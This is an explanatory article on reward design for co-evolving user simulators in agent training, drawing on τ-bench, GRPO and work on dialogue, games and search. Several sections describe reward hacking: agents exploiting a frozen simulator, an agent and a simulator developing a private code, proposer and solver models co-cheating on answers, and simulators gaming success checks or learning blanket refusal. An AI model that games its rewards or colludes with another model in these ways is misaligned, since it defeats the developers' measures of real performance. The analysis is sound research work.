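# What a co-evolving user simulator should be rewarded for: the agent's success, the agent's failure, or likeness to real users

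## How agents are trained with simulated users, and what the simulator can be rewarded for

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation, so that developers can train or test an AI agent without recruiting a person for every exchange. The agent is a language model that helps a user and can call tools, such as a customer-service assistant that looks up and changes orders in a shop's database. The simulator is usually a second language model that receives a short description of a customer and writes that customer's messages.

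Most developers keep the simulator frozen, or unchanged, while the agent learns. A co-evolving simulator changes in response to the agent's progress, so it needs its own reward. That reward could rise when the agent succeeds, when the agent fails, or when the simulator behaves like a real person, and developers can also combine these. The choice matters because the simulator shapes the conversations the agent practises on. Much of the evidence about this choice comes from frozen simulators or from related fields such as games and driving.

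### One training episode

Many experiments in this field use tasks from *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task comes with a database, tools for reading and changing it, a policy document for the agent, and an instruction, hidden from the agent, for the simulated user. The instruction specifies the user's identity and wishes precisely enough that only one final state of the database is correct.

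In one retail task, the user is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go.

Yao and colleagues include a test run of this task with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as the agent. The user opens by mentioning a couple of exchanges, without naming the items. The agent asks for an email address, the user declines and gives a name and zip code, and the agent finds the account. When the agent asks for details, the user describes only the keyboard. The agent checks the stock, offers two models, gets the user's approval and submits the exchange. The user brings up the thermostat only after that. The agent finds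 a suitable model, gets approval again and submits a second exchange. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the second request returns an error and the agent passes the case to a human.

An episode normally ends when the simulator writes a stop message. A program then checks whether the database matches the correct one and whether the agent told the user any required facts. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the agent's reward is the product of the two scores. Yusuf still has the wrong thermostat, so the reward is 0. These checks are fast and hard to dispute, but they can miss policy violations. An agent that made the right exchange without first asking for confirmation, as the policy requires, could still score 1.

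Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent, which is fair because the policy document required it to collect all the items first. But the simulated user also contributed, since a customer who named both items in the opening message would probably have got both exchanges. A reward for the simulator would push it towards playing either customers who name both items at the start or customers who don't.

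### From the reward to an update

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-reward actions more likely. For language models, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the actions are tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. A model's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, which is unrelated to the shop's policy document. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.

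Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, turned the τ-bench tasks into a training loop of this kind. Their agents were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a frozen GPT-4o played the user. The agent held eight separate conversations of at most 30 turns for each task. They dropped the check on what the agent told the user because they found it interfered with learning correct tool calls, and kept a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. They also excluded the user's messages and the tools' output from the update, so the agent learned only from its own tokens.

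The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods train an extra model, the critic, to estimate how well the agent ought to do. GRPO compares each conversation with the others on the same task:

advantage of conversation *i* = (reward *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

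If two of the eight conversations succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two successful conversations more likely and those in the other six less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

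GRPO usually also includes a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference model, often the agent as it was before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible outcome. It is zero when P and Q agree and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under Q. There are too many possible conversations to sum over, so training code estimates the value from sampled text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the estimate *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the reference model's probability for the sampled text divided by the current model's. Zhao and colleagues multiplied their penalty by only 0.001, so it constrained the model very weakly.

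### Why a frozen simulator is a weak teacher

The most obvious problem with a frozen simulator is the zero-advantage case. Once the agent handles Yusuf's exchange eight times out of eight, it learns nothing more from the task. A frozen simulator won't become vaguer or more forgetful to make the task harder, so the developer has to find new tasks or a new simulator.

Frozen simulators also make mistakes. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured the error rate in *τ²-Bench* (tau2-bench), the successor to τ-bench. It revises the retail and airline domains and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user also has tools, such as reading a phone's status bar or switching off airplane mode. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, annotators found simulator errors in 40% of retail conversations, 47% of airline conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. The errors made the task impossible to complete in 12%,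 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively. In training, the agent would get zero reward in each of these for a failure the simulator caused. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, whose state and tools limit what the simulated user can do or report.

A simulator that made no such errors could still behave unlike real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench with 451 human participants and found that users simulated by language models were too cooperative and too similar to one another.

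The most direct evidence that an agent can learn the simulator instead of the job comes from *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which reports two training runs of a Qwen-32B agent with a frozen DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The runs differed in the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. The simulator gives nearly the same reply in the same situation at a temperature of 0.1, but its replies vary much more at 1.0.

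The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned higher training rewards and reached them faster. Its τ²-bench scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 still played the user. When GPT-4.1 played the user, the agent's retail score climbed until roughly training step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, with no sign of the problem in the training reward. The agent trained with the high-temperature user earned lower training rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose and eventually overtook the other agent's.

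Zeng and colleagues call this simulator hacking and suggest that the agent had found phrasings that reliably drew hints or favourable answers out of DeepSeek-V3.2. That is plausible, but the score curves would look the same if the agent had practised on too narrow a range of conversations and did worse outside it. The comparison also used only one agent model and one simulator model, and the unfamiliar user was another language model, not a person. Under either explanation, an agent's reward can rise against a single frozen simulated user while its ability to serve other users falls. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, report the same kind of overfitting to a simulator's dominant way of responding.

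Frozen simulators can still be useful. Zeng and colleagues' main experiment raised a Qwen3-32B agent's τ²-bench score from 40.7% to 62.7% by training it to imitate worked examples, and then to 79.5% by reinforcement learning with the simulator at temperature 1.0. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and the final test, and their own experiment gives a reason to measure the score with a different simulated user as well.

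### A general formula for the simulator's reward

Training the simulator requires an objective separate from the agent's. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) define one reward for the simulated user's output and another for the agent's performance on the task. They train the simulator first and then freeze it. In a co-evolving setup, both models keep updating, so each trains with a partner that keeps changing.

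One formula covers most of the proposals:

**simulator reward = a·S + b·H − β·KL(simulator ‖ human model)**

S is 1 if the agent succeeds in a conversation and 0 if it fails. H is a score for human-likeness, such as the output of a discriminator, a model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The human model is a language model trained to imitate real users, and the KL term penalizes the simulator for departing from it. The weights b and β are zero or positive. The sign of a determines which of the three goals the simulator is rewarded for. If a is positive, the reward is cooperative, because the simulator scores higher when the agent succeeds. If a is negative, the reward is adversarial, and if a is zero, it depends only on realism.

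A difficulty target replaces a·S with a function that peaks at a chosen success rate. If p is the share of conversations on a task in which the agent succeeds, a simple choice is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it always or never does. One reason to aim for a success rate of one half is that, under GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, the absolute values of the advantages in a group of G conversations sum to 2G√(p(1 − p)), which is also largest at p = 1/2.

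Yusuf's task shows how far apart these rewards can pull. The success rates and human-likeness scores below are invented for illustration.

| What the simulated user does | p | H | Cooperative (a = 1) | Adversarial (a = −1) | Difficulty target 4p(1 − p) | Realism only (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names both items and reminds the agent to use one exchange | 0.95 | 0.2 | **0.95** | −0.95 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
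| Describes the keyboard, mentions the thermostat later | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.84 | **0.8** |
| Does the same, and changes his mind twice about the keyboard | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | **1.00** | 0.4 |
| Refuses to give an email address or a zip code | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.00 | **0.00** | 0.00 | 0.1 |

Each reward favours a different simulated customer. The adversarial reward favours one who asks for an exchange and then won't let anyone find his account, so the agent learns nothing from him. Whether adding realism helps depends on the weights. With a = −1 and b = 0.5, this customer still scores best, at 0.05. With b = 2, the customer who mentions the thermostat late scores best, at 0.9. A validity constraint instead discards any conversation in which the simulated user abandons the assigned goal or behaves implausibly, however much reward it would have earned.

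The order of the two models in the KL term also matters. KL(simulator ‖ human model) is very large when the simulator does something that people almost never do, but it can stay small when the simulator leaves out things that people often do. If half of all customers name both items at once and half don't, a simulator that always names both has a KL of only log 2, about 0.69, even though it never behaves like the other half.

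### What the simulator controls

A simulator can influence three parts of an episode: the task and user profile, what the user says, and whether the user declares success. Whether a given reward is harmless or seriously harmful can depend on which part it affects.

*The task and user profile* are fixed in advance in τ-bench, where people wrote and checked each instruction. Other designs generate tasks automatically. Barres and colleagues used a program to assemble 2,285 telecom tasks from small faults with known repairs. They selected 114 of these and randomly assigned each an easy persona, a hard persona or none. The hard persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is confused by technical terms. A simulator that controlled the task and profile could pick harder goals or less patient customers. It could also invent a request that no agent can satisfy, so someone has to verify that a solution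 exists.

*What the user says* covers the user's wording, patience and mistakes, and the order in which they reveal facts, all with the goal held fixed. The customers in the table differ only in this way. In the telecom tasks, it also includes what the user does with the phone.

*Whether the user declares success* determines who computes S. Zhou and colleagues note that simulators both produce the user's turns and judge the agent, and that they can resemble people in one role but not the other. The simulators were generous judges, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding those of human participants by 18% of the scale. If the simulator's own verdict supplies S, the simulator can raise its reward without any change in the agent. It can declare every conversation a success under a cooperative reward, or complain whatever the agent does under an adversarial one.

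τ-bench avoids this by reading S from the database. Even there the separation has gaps. The simulator writes the stop message, so an adversarial one could end the conversation after a single turn, before the agent has changed anything, and collect a failure on any task that requires a change. In the telecom tasks the check reads the state of the user's phone, which the user's own tools can alter. A cooperative simulator could turn off airplane mode unprompted and earn its reward while the agent did nothing useful. Barres and colleagues designed their frozen user to act only on the agent's requests. A simulator trained on S would have a reason to break that rule.

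## Rewarding the simulator when the agent succeeds

The best argument for a cooperative reward is that most customers want the task done. Yusuf Rossi, for example, wants his keyboard and thermostat exchanged, and he would answer a sensible question if it helped. A simulator that obstructs the agent or garbles its own instructions is a poor model of him. A cooperative reward trains the simulator to stop making errors that leave a task impossible.

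This reward also helps a weak agent start learning. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, a GRPO group of eight conversations has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no success, in which case the agent learns nothing from it. If a clearer user raises the success rate to 30%, that chance falls to about 6% (0.7⁸). The simulator also learns from groups that contain both successes and failures.

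Joint training should also be fairly stable, because both models are trained to raise the same quantity, the pair's expected success rate. If developers update one model at a time, with accurate gradients and small enough steps, that rate cannot fall. An adversarial reward doesn't guarantee this, since one model's gain is the other's loss and training can cycle. But the guarantee covers only the agent's success with the simulator it trains with, and most of the problems with cooperative rewards arise because that success may not carry over to other users.

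### Early experiments in joint training

In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) trained an agent and a user simulator to talk about restaurants in Cambridge. Both models first learned to imitate recorded dialogues from the public DSTC2 dataset. Reinforcement learning then updated the models in turn, each for 100 conversations while the other stayed fixed. Both received the same reward, which rose as the agent's estimate of the user's goal came closer to the true goal.

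After imitation alone, the agent and simulated user succeeded in 35.3% of dialogues. Training only the agent raised this to about 50%, and training both raised it to 61.1% or 64.7%, depending on the algorithm. The additional gain from training both is hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the user may have become easier to serve. Liu and Lane recognized part of this problem and kept the user's choices random during testing, partly to stop the two models from "exploiting the game".

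*Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (Papangelis, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used the same restaurant data but gave the simulated user and the agent slightly different rewards. Both gained reward for a successful dialogue and lost a little for every turn. The user also lost reward for each request it failed to express, and the agent for each request it left unanswered. The jointly trained pair succeeded in 66.3% of dialogues, compared with 46.3% for a pair trained only by imitation.

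Those figures come from partners that had trained together. Papangelis and colleagues also tested agents with a rule-based user they had not trained with, in a simpler version where the models exchanged dialogue acts (coded intentions such as "request the phone number") instead of sentences. The jointly trained agent succeeded 95% of the time, and an imitation-trained agent 81%. So joint training can produce skills that carry over to a new partner, at least when both sides must use a small fixed set of moves.

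*Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (Takanobu, Liang and Huang, 2020) reports the fullest early test of this approach. Its tasks, from the MultiWOZ dataset, could span several services, such as booking a train and then a restaurant. The reward had three parts. The first rewarded both models for completing the task quickly. The second penalised the agent for late answers. The third rewarded the user simulator for stating every requirement and request, and penalised it for asking questions before it had finished stating its requirements.

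They tested each trained model with its partner and with a rule-based partner that had taken no part in training:

| Who talks with whom | Success after imitation only | Success after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own trained user | 49.7% | 70.1% |
| Agent with a rule-based user | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Trained user with a rule-based agent | 51.7% | 83.7% |

The pair's success rate rose 20 points, but the agent gained only 3.5 points with the outside user, while the user gained 32 with the outside agent. Most of the pair's improvement seems to have come from the user learning to state its goal properly. The results of training one side at a time also support this, since updating only the user raised the pair's success from 49.7% to 60.2%, while updating only the agent raised it to 51.1%.

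Takanobu and colleagues also reran Liu and Lane's method on these tasks. It raised the agent's success rate with its partner simulator to 64.6%, but its success rate with the rule-based user fell slightly, to 82.5%. An agent trained directly with the rule-based user reached 92.1%. Paid judges preferred the jointly trained pair's dialogues to those of the baselines, but they only read transcripts and did not talk with the agent.

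These experiments are good evidence that a cooperative reward can repair a bad simulator, but weaker evidence that it teaches the agent much. They also used small models and started with a poor user simulator, whereas a modern language model can already state a customer's goal clearly.

### A recommender that pays its user for good judgement

CoARS, a 2026 system, looks like a modern descendant of this work. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems*, train a recommender and a simulated user together. The recommender proposes an item with a reason, the user accepts or rejects it with a reason, and they continue until the user accepts or the turns run out. But the user's reward is not simply the recommender's success:

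user reward = (2·hit − 1) · (2s − 1) · (1 − 0.1·q·(2s − 1))

Here *hit* is 1 if the item matches the one recorded in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The acceptance score *s* runs from 0 for firm rejection to 1 for full acceptance. The last factor makes a small adjustment for *q*, which measures how similar the user is to other people who have interacted with the item. With *q* at zero, the user earns +1 for either fully accepting the right item or firmly rejecting a wrong one. The user is therefore rewarded for accurate judgement, even on turns when the recommender fails and receives a negative reward.

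The penalty for accepting a wrong item removes the easiest way for the simulator to earn a reward, which is to accept everything. However, Wang and colleagues drop every turn on which the simulated user accepts a wrong item, because the dataset may not record that the real person would have liked it. That concern is reasonable, but dropping those turns means that an over-agreeable simulator never receives the penalty. It can learn to reject wrong items only from the turns where it happens to reject them. Wang and colleagues report better recommendations and closer agreement with user preferences than earlier systems. Those results support training both the agent and the simulator, but they provide little evidence about a reward based purely on the agent's success.

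### How two models can come to share a code

Collusion happens when the agent and simulator raise their shared reward through habits that work only between the two of them. Ordinary training updates can produce these habits without either model representing them as a plan.

Suppose a user wants to book a seat. The seat can be by the window or the aisle, at the front or the back, and near an exit or away from one. That makes eight preferences, all equally common, and an honest agent can identify the right one with three yes/no questions. Suppose that the agent misreads 5% of answers, that both models earn 1 for a correct booking, and that both lose 0.05 for each question. These numbers are invented, although Papangelis and Takanobu both used small charges of this kind for each turn. A code could then develop as follows:

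1. By chance, the simulator opens with "hey" slightly more often when the user wants a window seat.
2. When the agent is unsure how to read an answer about the window, it does a little better if it also takes the greeting into account. Training strengthens that habit.
3. The simulator now earns more when its greeting matches the preference, so training strengthens the match.
4. Once the greeting predicts the window preference reliably, the agent can skip that question and save 0.05.
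5. The same thing happens with the other two preferences, until eight different openings stand for eight different seats.

| Preferences carried by the greeting | Questions asked | Success in training | Reward in training | Success with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 0.71 | 86% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 0.80 | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.90 | 24% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 12.5% |

In the last column, the person's greeting has nothing to do with the seat they want. The agent then has an even chance of getting right each preference it doesn't ask about. If it asks about none of the three, it books the correct seat 1 time in 8, whichever greetings people tend to use.

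Every step towards the code raises the training reward, so a developer watching the reward would see steady progress. Further training would not correct the problem, because GRPO gives no update to a pair that always succeeds without asking anything. A frozen simulator carries some of this risk too, since the agent can exploit any regularity already in its replies. With a cooperative reward, the simulator also learns to make those regularities stronger.

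### Private languages and partners that fail with people

The closest experimental match to the seat example is in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017). The work followed research on visual dialogue, in which models talk about images, but it replaced the images with 64 abstract objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One model saw an object. The other asked two questions and then had to report two of the object's properties, such as colour and shape. The models began with only meaningless symbols, and they received the same reward.

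When each side had 64 symbols, the answering model mostly ignored the questions. It sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, and the questioner looked up the answer in what was in effect a shared codebook. The two models were nearly perfect in training but scored 25.6% on objects they had not seen. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, and the models still found a private scheme. Symbols came to stand for individual properties only when the answering model had four symbols and no memory of the previous round.

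This result shows how easily models can develop a code when nothing ties them to human language. It probably overstates the danger for a simulator that starts out fluent in English and answers questions in an ordinary way. The 25.6% is also for new objects with the same partner, and a new partner would not have known the codebook.

Models that start from human language can also drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to negotiate over books, hats and balls, first by imitating 5,808 human negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. Each side had its own values for the items, so their interests overlapped only in part, but both scored zero if they failed to agree. When the researchers updated both negotiators, the language diverged from human language, so they froze the partner and gave the learning model one round of imitation after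 every four reinforcement updates. A KL penalty is a common alternative to these rounds of imitation.

With this safer version, Lewis and colleagues prevented the worst drift in language, but the negotiating habits that worked on the simulated partner still transferred badly to people. Against the frozen partner, reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, the average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. In the deals the model did close, its average rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4.

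Collusion can also arise without language. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Agents that trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of other learning agents, scored highly with those partners but much worse with people. Agents that trained with a model of human play generally did better with people.

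Carroll and colleagues give a reason that applies directly to user simulators. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, an agent that has learned the best defensive strategy cannot do worse when its opponent makes mistakes. In a cooperative game it can, because it may rely on its partner to make a particular move at a particular moment, and both suffer if a person does something else. The high training scores in the kitchen game were real, since the rules checked every delivery, but they measured how well the agent and its training partner played together.

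### Co-cheating between a question writer and a solver

Two models can also come to share mistakes. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies search agents that generate their own training questions. A proposer model reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and a solver model searches for the answer without being given the document. No one checks the proposer's answer, so the system treats an answer as correct when the two models agree.

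If the proposer writes a wrong answer, the solver can learn it. When the proposer later writes another question from the same document, the solver may repeat the error, and the proposer is then rewarded for a question that seems to have been answered. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating and note that it does not imply deliberate coordination. They measured it with a separate model that checked saved answers against the documents and had no influence on training. In the first round, the proposer and solver agreed on a wrong answer in 0.4% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% with a 9-billion-parameter model. By the third round, these rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%.

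The solver answered each question five times. The proposer received the highest reward when exactly one answer matched its own, and no reward when none or all of them did. This reward was not cooperative in the usual sense, so co-cheating is also a risk for rewards that target a level of difficulty, whenever the measure of success comes from the two models themselves.

Checking each question before training helped only a little. Chen and colleagues had the same model answer each question three times with the document and three times without it, and kept the question if the two majority answers matched. False agreement fell to 5.7% and 7.2%, presumably because a model that checks itself tends to repeat its own errors.

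Their main remedy, CrossFit, divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each solver then gets the questions from the other group, so the solver that determines the proposer's reward has never trained on answers drawn from the same document. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. Average accuracy on seven outside question sets rose from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger.

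A further comparison, which replayed the same 3,000 saved questions with different scoring solvers, explains why it worked. A separate solver trained on the same documents was no improvement, with false agreement at 6.4% and 8.7%. Splitting the solvers by document reduced false agreement to 0.4% and 0.1%. The scorer's independence came from its training history, not from adding another model.

### A meta-agent that edits the simulated user

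*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, Claude Code, to edit the simulated user instead of giving the user a reward. This "meta-agent" monitors the training run and also edits the environment, the agent's reward and the training settings. Its job is to improve the agent's training, so its objective is closest to a cooperative one, although it can also make tasks harder once the agent's recent success rate reaches 80%.

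In half of the conversations on ColBench, a programming benchmark, a language model played the user. In the other half, the user was a program that followed explicit rules about which facts to reveal and when. The meta-agent could change those rules during training.

The overall gains are large. On ColBench, the agent has to question a collaborator who can see a hidden reference solution. A 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.600 on the stricter success measure, compared with 0.439 for the best earlier method. On τ²-bench, its average rose from 18.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 21.5%. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the ColBench tests but not in training, so the gain there carried over to another simulated user. Cai and colleagues did not test the agents with people or match the total computing budget across methods.

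It is much less clear that editing the user produced these gains. In the simulator ablation, the ColBench success score was 0.200 with the language-model user alone, 0.177 with the rule-based user and 0.213 with the mixture. The spread between repeated evaluations reached 0.044, so the mixture's advantage could be noise, and all three scores are far below 0.600. No edit to the user had a confirmed benefit in the log of the two ColBench runs that Cai and colleagues analysed. The meta-agent reversed some of these edits, and others had no clear effect. It also repaired a faulty counter that had left 41% of episodes deadlocked, and this may have contributed more to the gains than those edits did.

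Two of the reversed edits show what a cooperative reward would have encouraged:

- **More facts per reply.** The meta-agent raised the number of facts that the user could reveal in one reply from one to three. The user then produced replies of 837 characters that disclosed the reference solution.
- **Volunteering facts sooner.** The user had been offering an unrequested fact at intervals of 10, and the meta-agent cut the interval to 5. A measure of success rose, while the share of the agent's turns that asked a question fell from 40% to 26%.

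In both cases the conversation became easier and the agent got less practice at the skill the benchmark was meant to teach. The meta-agent detected the problem because it checked the agent's behaviour as well as its success. A simulator trained only on S would have received more reward for volunteering facts sooner, and nothing in its objective would have reversed the change.

### What the repairs leave in place

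The most direct fix is to withhold from the simulator any information it should not reveal. A user doesn't need the reference solution to a programming task to explain what the program should do, and a simulator that never sees the solution can't leak it. CoARS benefits from this separation because its simulated user judges items from a history of past behaviour, and the system uses the recorded correct item only to calculate the reward.

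The simulator still needs some information, though. In the seat example, the user must know which seat to ask for. Developers can only restrict how the user reveals that information, and such restrictions are easy to get wrong. EAU limited how many facts the user could reveal but didn't count repeats. It also had a filter against one type of revealing fact, but the observed leak came through another type. Fixed sentence templates, like those Liu and Lane used, would stop the wording of a greeting from carrying a code, but the order in which the user states its requirements could still carry one.

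If an outside program checks success by reading the result from a shop's database, the two models cannot earn reward by agreeing on a wrong answer or declaring a failed task complete. This would remove the false agreement in co-cheating, but it would not prevent the seat code, because the agent does book the correct seat in training. Kottur's models and the Overcooked agents also earned their rewards under accurate scoring.

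CrossFit suggests a stronger check. A developer could train two agents with two different simulators, and reward each simulator for success with the agent it had not trained. A private greeting would then bring no reward, since the other agent would not have learned what it meant, while clear answers would still help. This extrapolates from Chen and colleagues' work, which used search questions and no simulated user. The check would also require much more computing, as CrossFit raised the computing budget by 72% and 79% for the two model sizes. Two agents built from the same language model might also share conventions from the start, which this check would not detect.

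The third repair is to reward the simulated user for pursuing its own goal. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for sales and recruitment calls, where the agent's success and the user's interests can conflict. An ordinary simulated customer often gives in when the agent pushes. The *UserLM-R1* simulator reasons privately before each reply, and training rewards it for staying in character, managing its goals sensibly, and recognising and resisting manipulation. The simulator is trained before the agent and then frozen, so it does not co-evolve, but the same reward could be used for a simulator that does.

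Reinforcement learning with these rewards raised the 8-billion-parameter simulator's score for progress towards its goals from 39.4 to 46.0. On a test with 11 kinds of manipulation, such as false urgency, its score for strategy rose from 56.9 to 60.0. The retail and hiring agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with the simulator did better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1 as the user, particularly with assertive or exacting users.

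This is a good remedy for a simulated user that gives in too easily, but the reward depends on a written rubric. The rubric rewards counterattacking and seizing the initiative, and many real customers do neither. The definition of the user's goal also matters. When Papangelis and colleagues rewarded each side for success as seen from its own position, overall performance fell. The simulated user stopped repeating its requirements after a wrong offer, because stating them once was enough to count as success from its position.

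Rewarding the simulator for reaching the user's own goal also doesn't prevent a private code when both sides want the same outcome. A person booking a seat wants the right seat, and the agent earns its reward by booking it. The two rewards are then the same, so the greeting that gets the seat booked without any questions still earns the most.

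## Rewarding the simulator when the agent fails, or when the task is hard enough

An adversarial reward removes the simulator's incentive to develop a private code with the agent, because the simulator loses reward whenever the agent succeeds. A greeting that told the agent which seat to book would lower the simulator's reward, so training would make such greetings less common. The reward also trains the simulator to create situations that the agent handles badly. If the agent submits Yusuf Rossi's first exchange without asking about other items, the simulator will learn to mention the thermostat late, and will keep doing so until the agent learns to ask.

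### The case for an adversary

Developers can only write test cases for the weaknesses they think of. An adversarial simulator can find others. Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) tried to show this in *RL-ADA* with a bank's customer-service agent. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter model, had to choose among six tools for customers with 78 different intentions. A 7-billion-parameter model played the customer and earned its main reward when the agent chose the wrong tool. It was also rewarded for realistic language and penalised for naming the intention outright. The two models trained in turns, each staying frozen while the other trained.

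The agent won 59% of conversations in the first match and 68% after a round of training. Its win rate fell to 56% after the customer trained, rose to 64% after the agent's next round, and fell to 62% after the customer's next round. These changes are close to the run-to-run variation of about 8 points, but they are consistent with a customer that gets harder to beat as the agent improves.

The customer model also developed a tactic that Narayanan and colleagues call Contextual Camouflage. It named roughly the right subject but buried it in merchant names, amounts and other details that made the wrong tool look plausible. They say nobody specified this tactic, but that is only partly true, because the realism and concealment terms already favoured detailed, indirect language. They identified the tactic by reading transcripts and did not measure it directly. On 12 held-out scenarios, the agent's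 accuracy in choosing tools rose from 75% to 100%, and its full-pass rate rose from 25% to 50%. The experiment did not include an agent trained with a frozen customer, so it can't show how much the adversarial customer contributed to these gains.

The theoretical argument for an adversary is about the worst case. An agent that fails every customer who changes address halfway through an order can still have a 99% success rate if those customers make up 1% of the total. A zero-sum objective judges the agent by the user it handles worst:

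**max over agents ( min over users ( probability that the agent succeeds with that user ) )**

The agent's reward is S and the simulator's is −S, so whatever one gains the other loses. If an agent succeeds at a rate of *v* with its worst user, it succeeds at least that often with every user the simulator could have played, which an average success rate can't guarantee. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the same idea for testing, by searching for the most damaging conversation on each task while keeping the user's hidden goal fixed.

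### The user who always wins

The promise is of little use if *v* is zero, as it is in an unrestricted conversation. Whatever the agent says, a user can refuse to identify himself, withhold the one fact the agent needs, or change his mind after every offer. The worst-case success rate is therefore zero for every agent, and the objective gives an excellent agent the same score as one that writes gibberish. This problem doesn't arise in board games, because their rules don't let a player win by refusing to play.

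Learning also stops, unless a KL penalty or some other term pulls the simulator back. If Yusuf never lets the agent find his account, the agent and the simulator each get the same reward on every attempt, so neither has any advantages to learn from.

A simulator rewarded when the agent fails is likely to learn to refuse to cooperate. A subtle trap earns reward only until the agent learns to avoid it, but a refusal makes every agent fail, so it keeps earning reward.

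Phan and colleagues came across such a user by accident. They asked Claude Opus 5 to play a person whose views the agent would try to change, and the model declined on all 672 turns. Their software filled in a fixed reply and left the person's opinion unchanged, so every agent scored 0.00. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same prompt normally. The refusals did not come from adversarial training, but a simulator that had learned to refuse would produce equally uninformative scores.

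### Adding a bonus for rational resistance

MASP, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, built for persuasion, negotiation and emotional support, tries to keep the adversary while discouraging blanket refusal. At each turn, the simulated user earns:

user reward = −w₁ · (progress towards the agent's goal) + w₂ · q

A frozen model estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions from the conversation. Progress is how far these estimates have moved towards a target, such as intending to donate to a charity. A judge model sets *q* to +1 if the reply is rational for someone in that state of mind and −1 if it isn't. Because progress is measured at every turn, the agent can also learn from a user who softened a little before saying no.

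On a charity-persuasion test, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded in 78.8% of conversations with the adversarially trained user, compared with 61.6% for a version without the adversarial training. With a user trained only to imitate people, the figures were 85.9% and 67.7%, so the advantage was not limited to the user the agent had trained against.

However, both versions had hand-built aids during the test, including one that helped the agent close the conversation. Without these aids, the adversarially trained agent's success rates fell to 62.6% and 60.6% with the two users. An agent trained only by imitation scored 57.6% and 61.6%. With 99 test conversations, those differences could easily be noise.

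It is also unclear whether the rationality bonus works, because the ablation (a set of runs that each leave out one component) never removes it. In principle, a simulator could earn the bonus while blocking all progress by playing a person who doesn't want to donate, since that person can rationally say no at every turn.

### Regret: comparing the learner with a second agent

Research on training curricula offers a repair that doesn't depend on a judge. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, a system in which one model designs tasks and two agents attempt them. The designer's reward is the learner's regret:

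**regret = second agent's score − learner's score**

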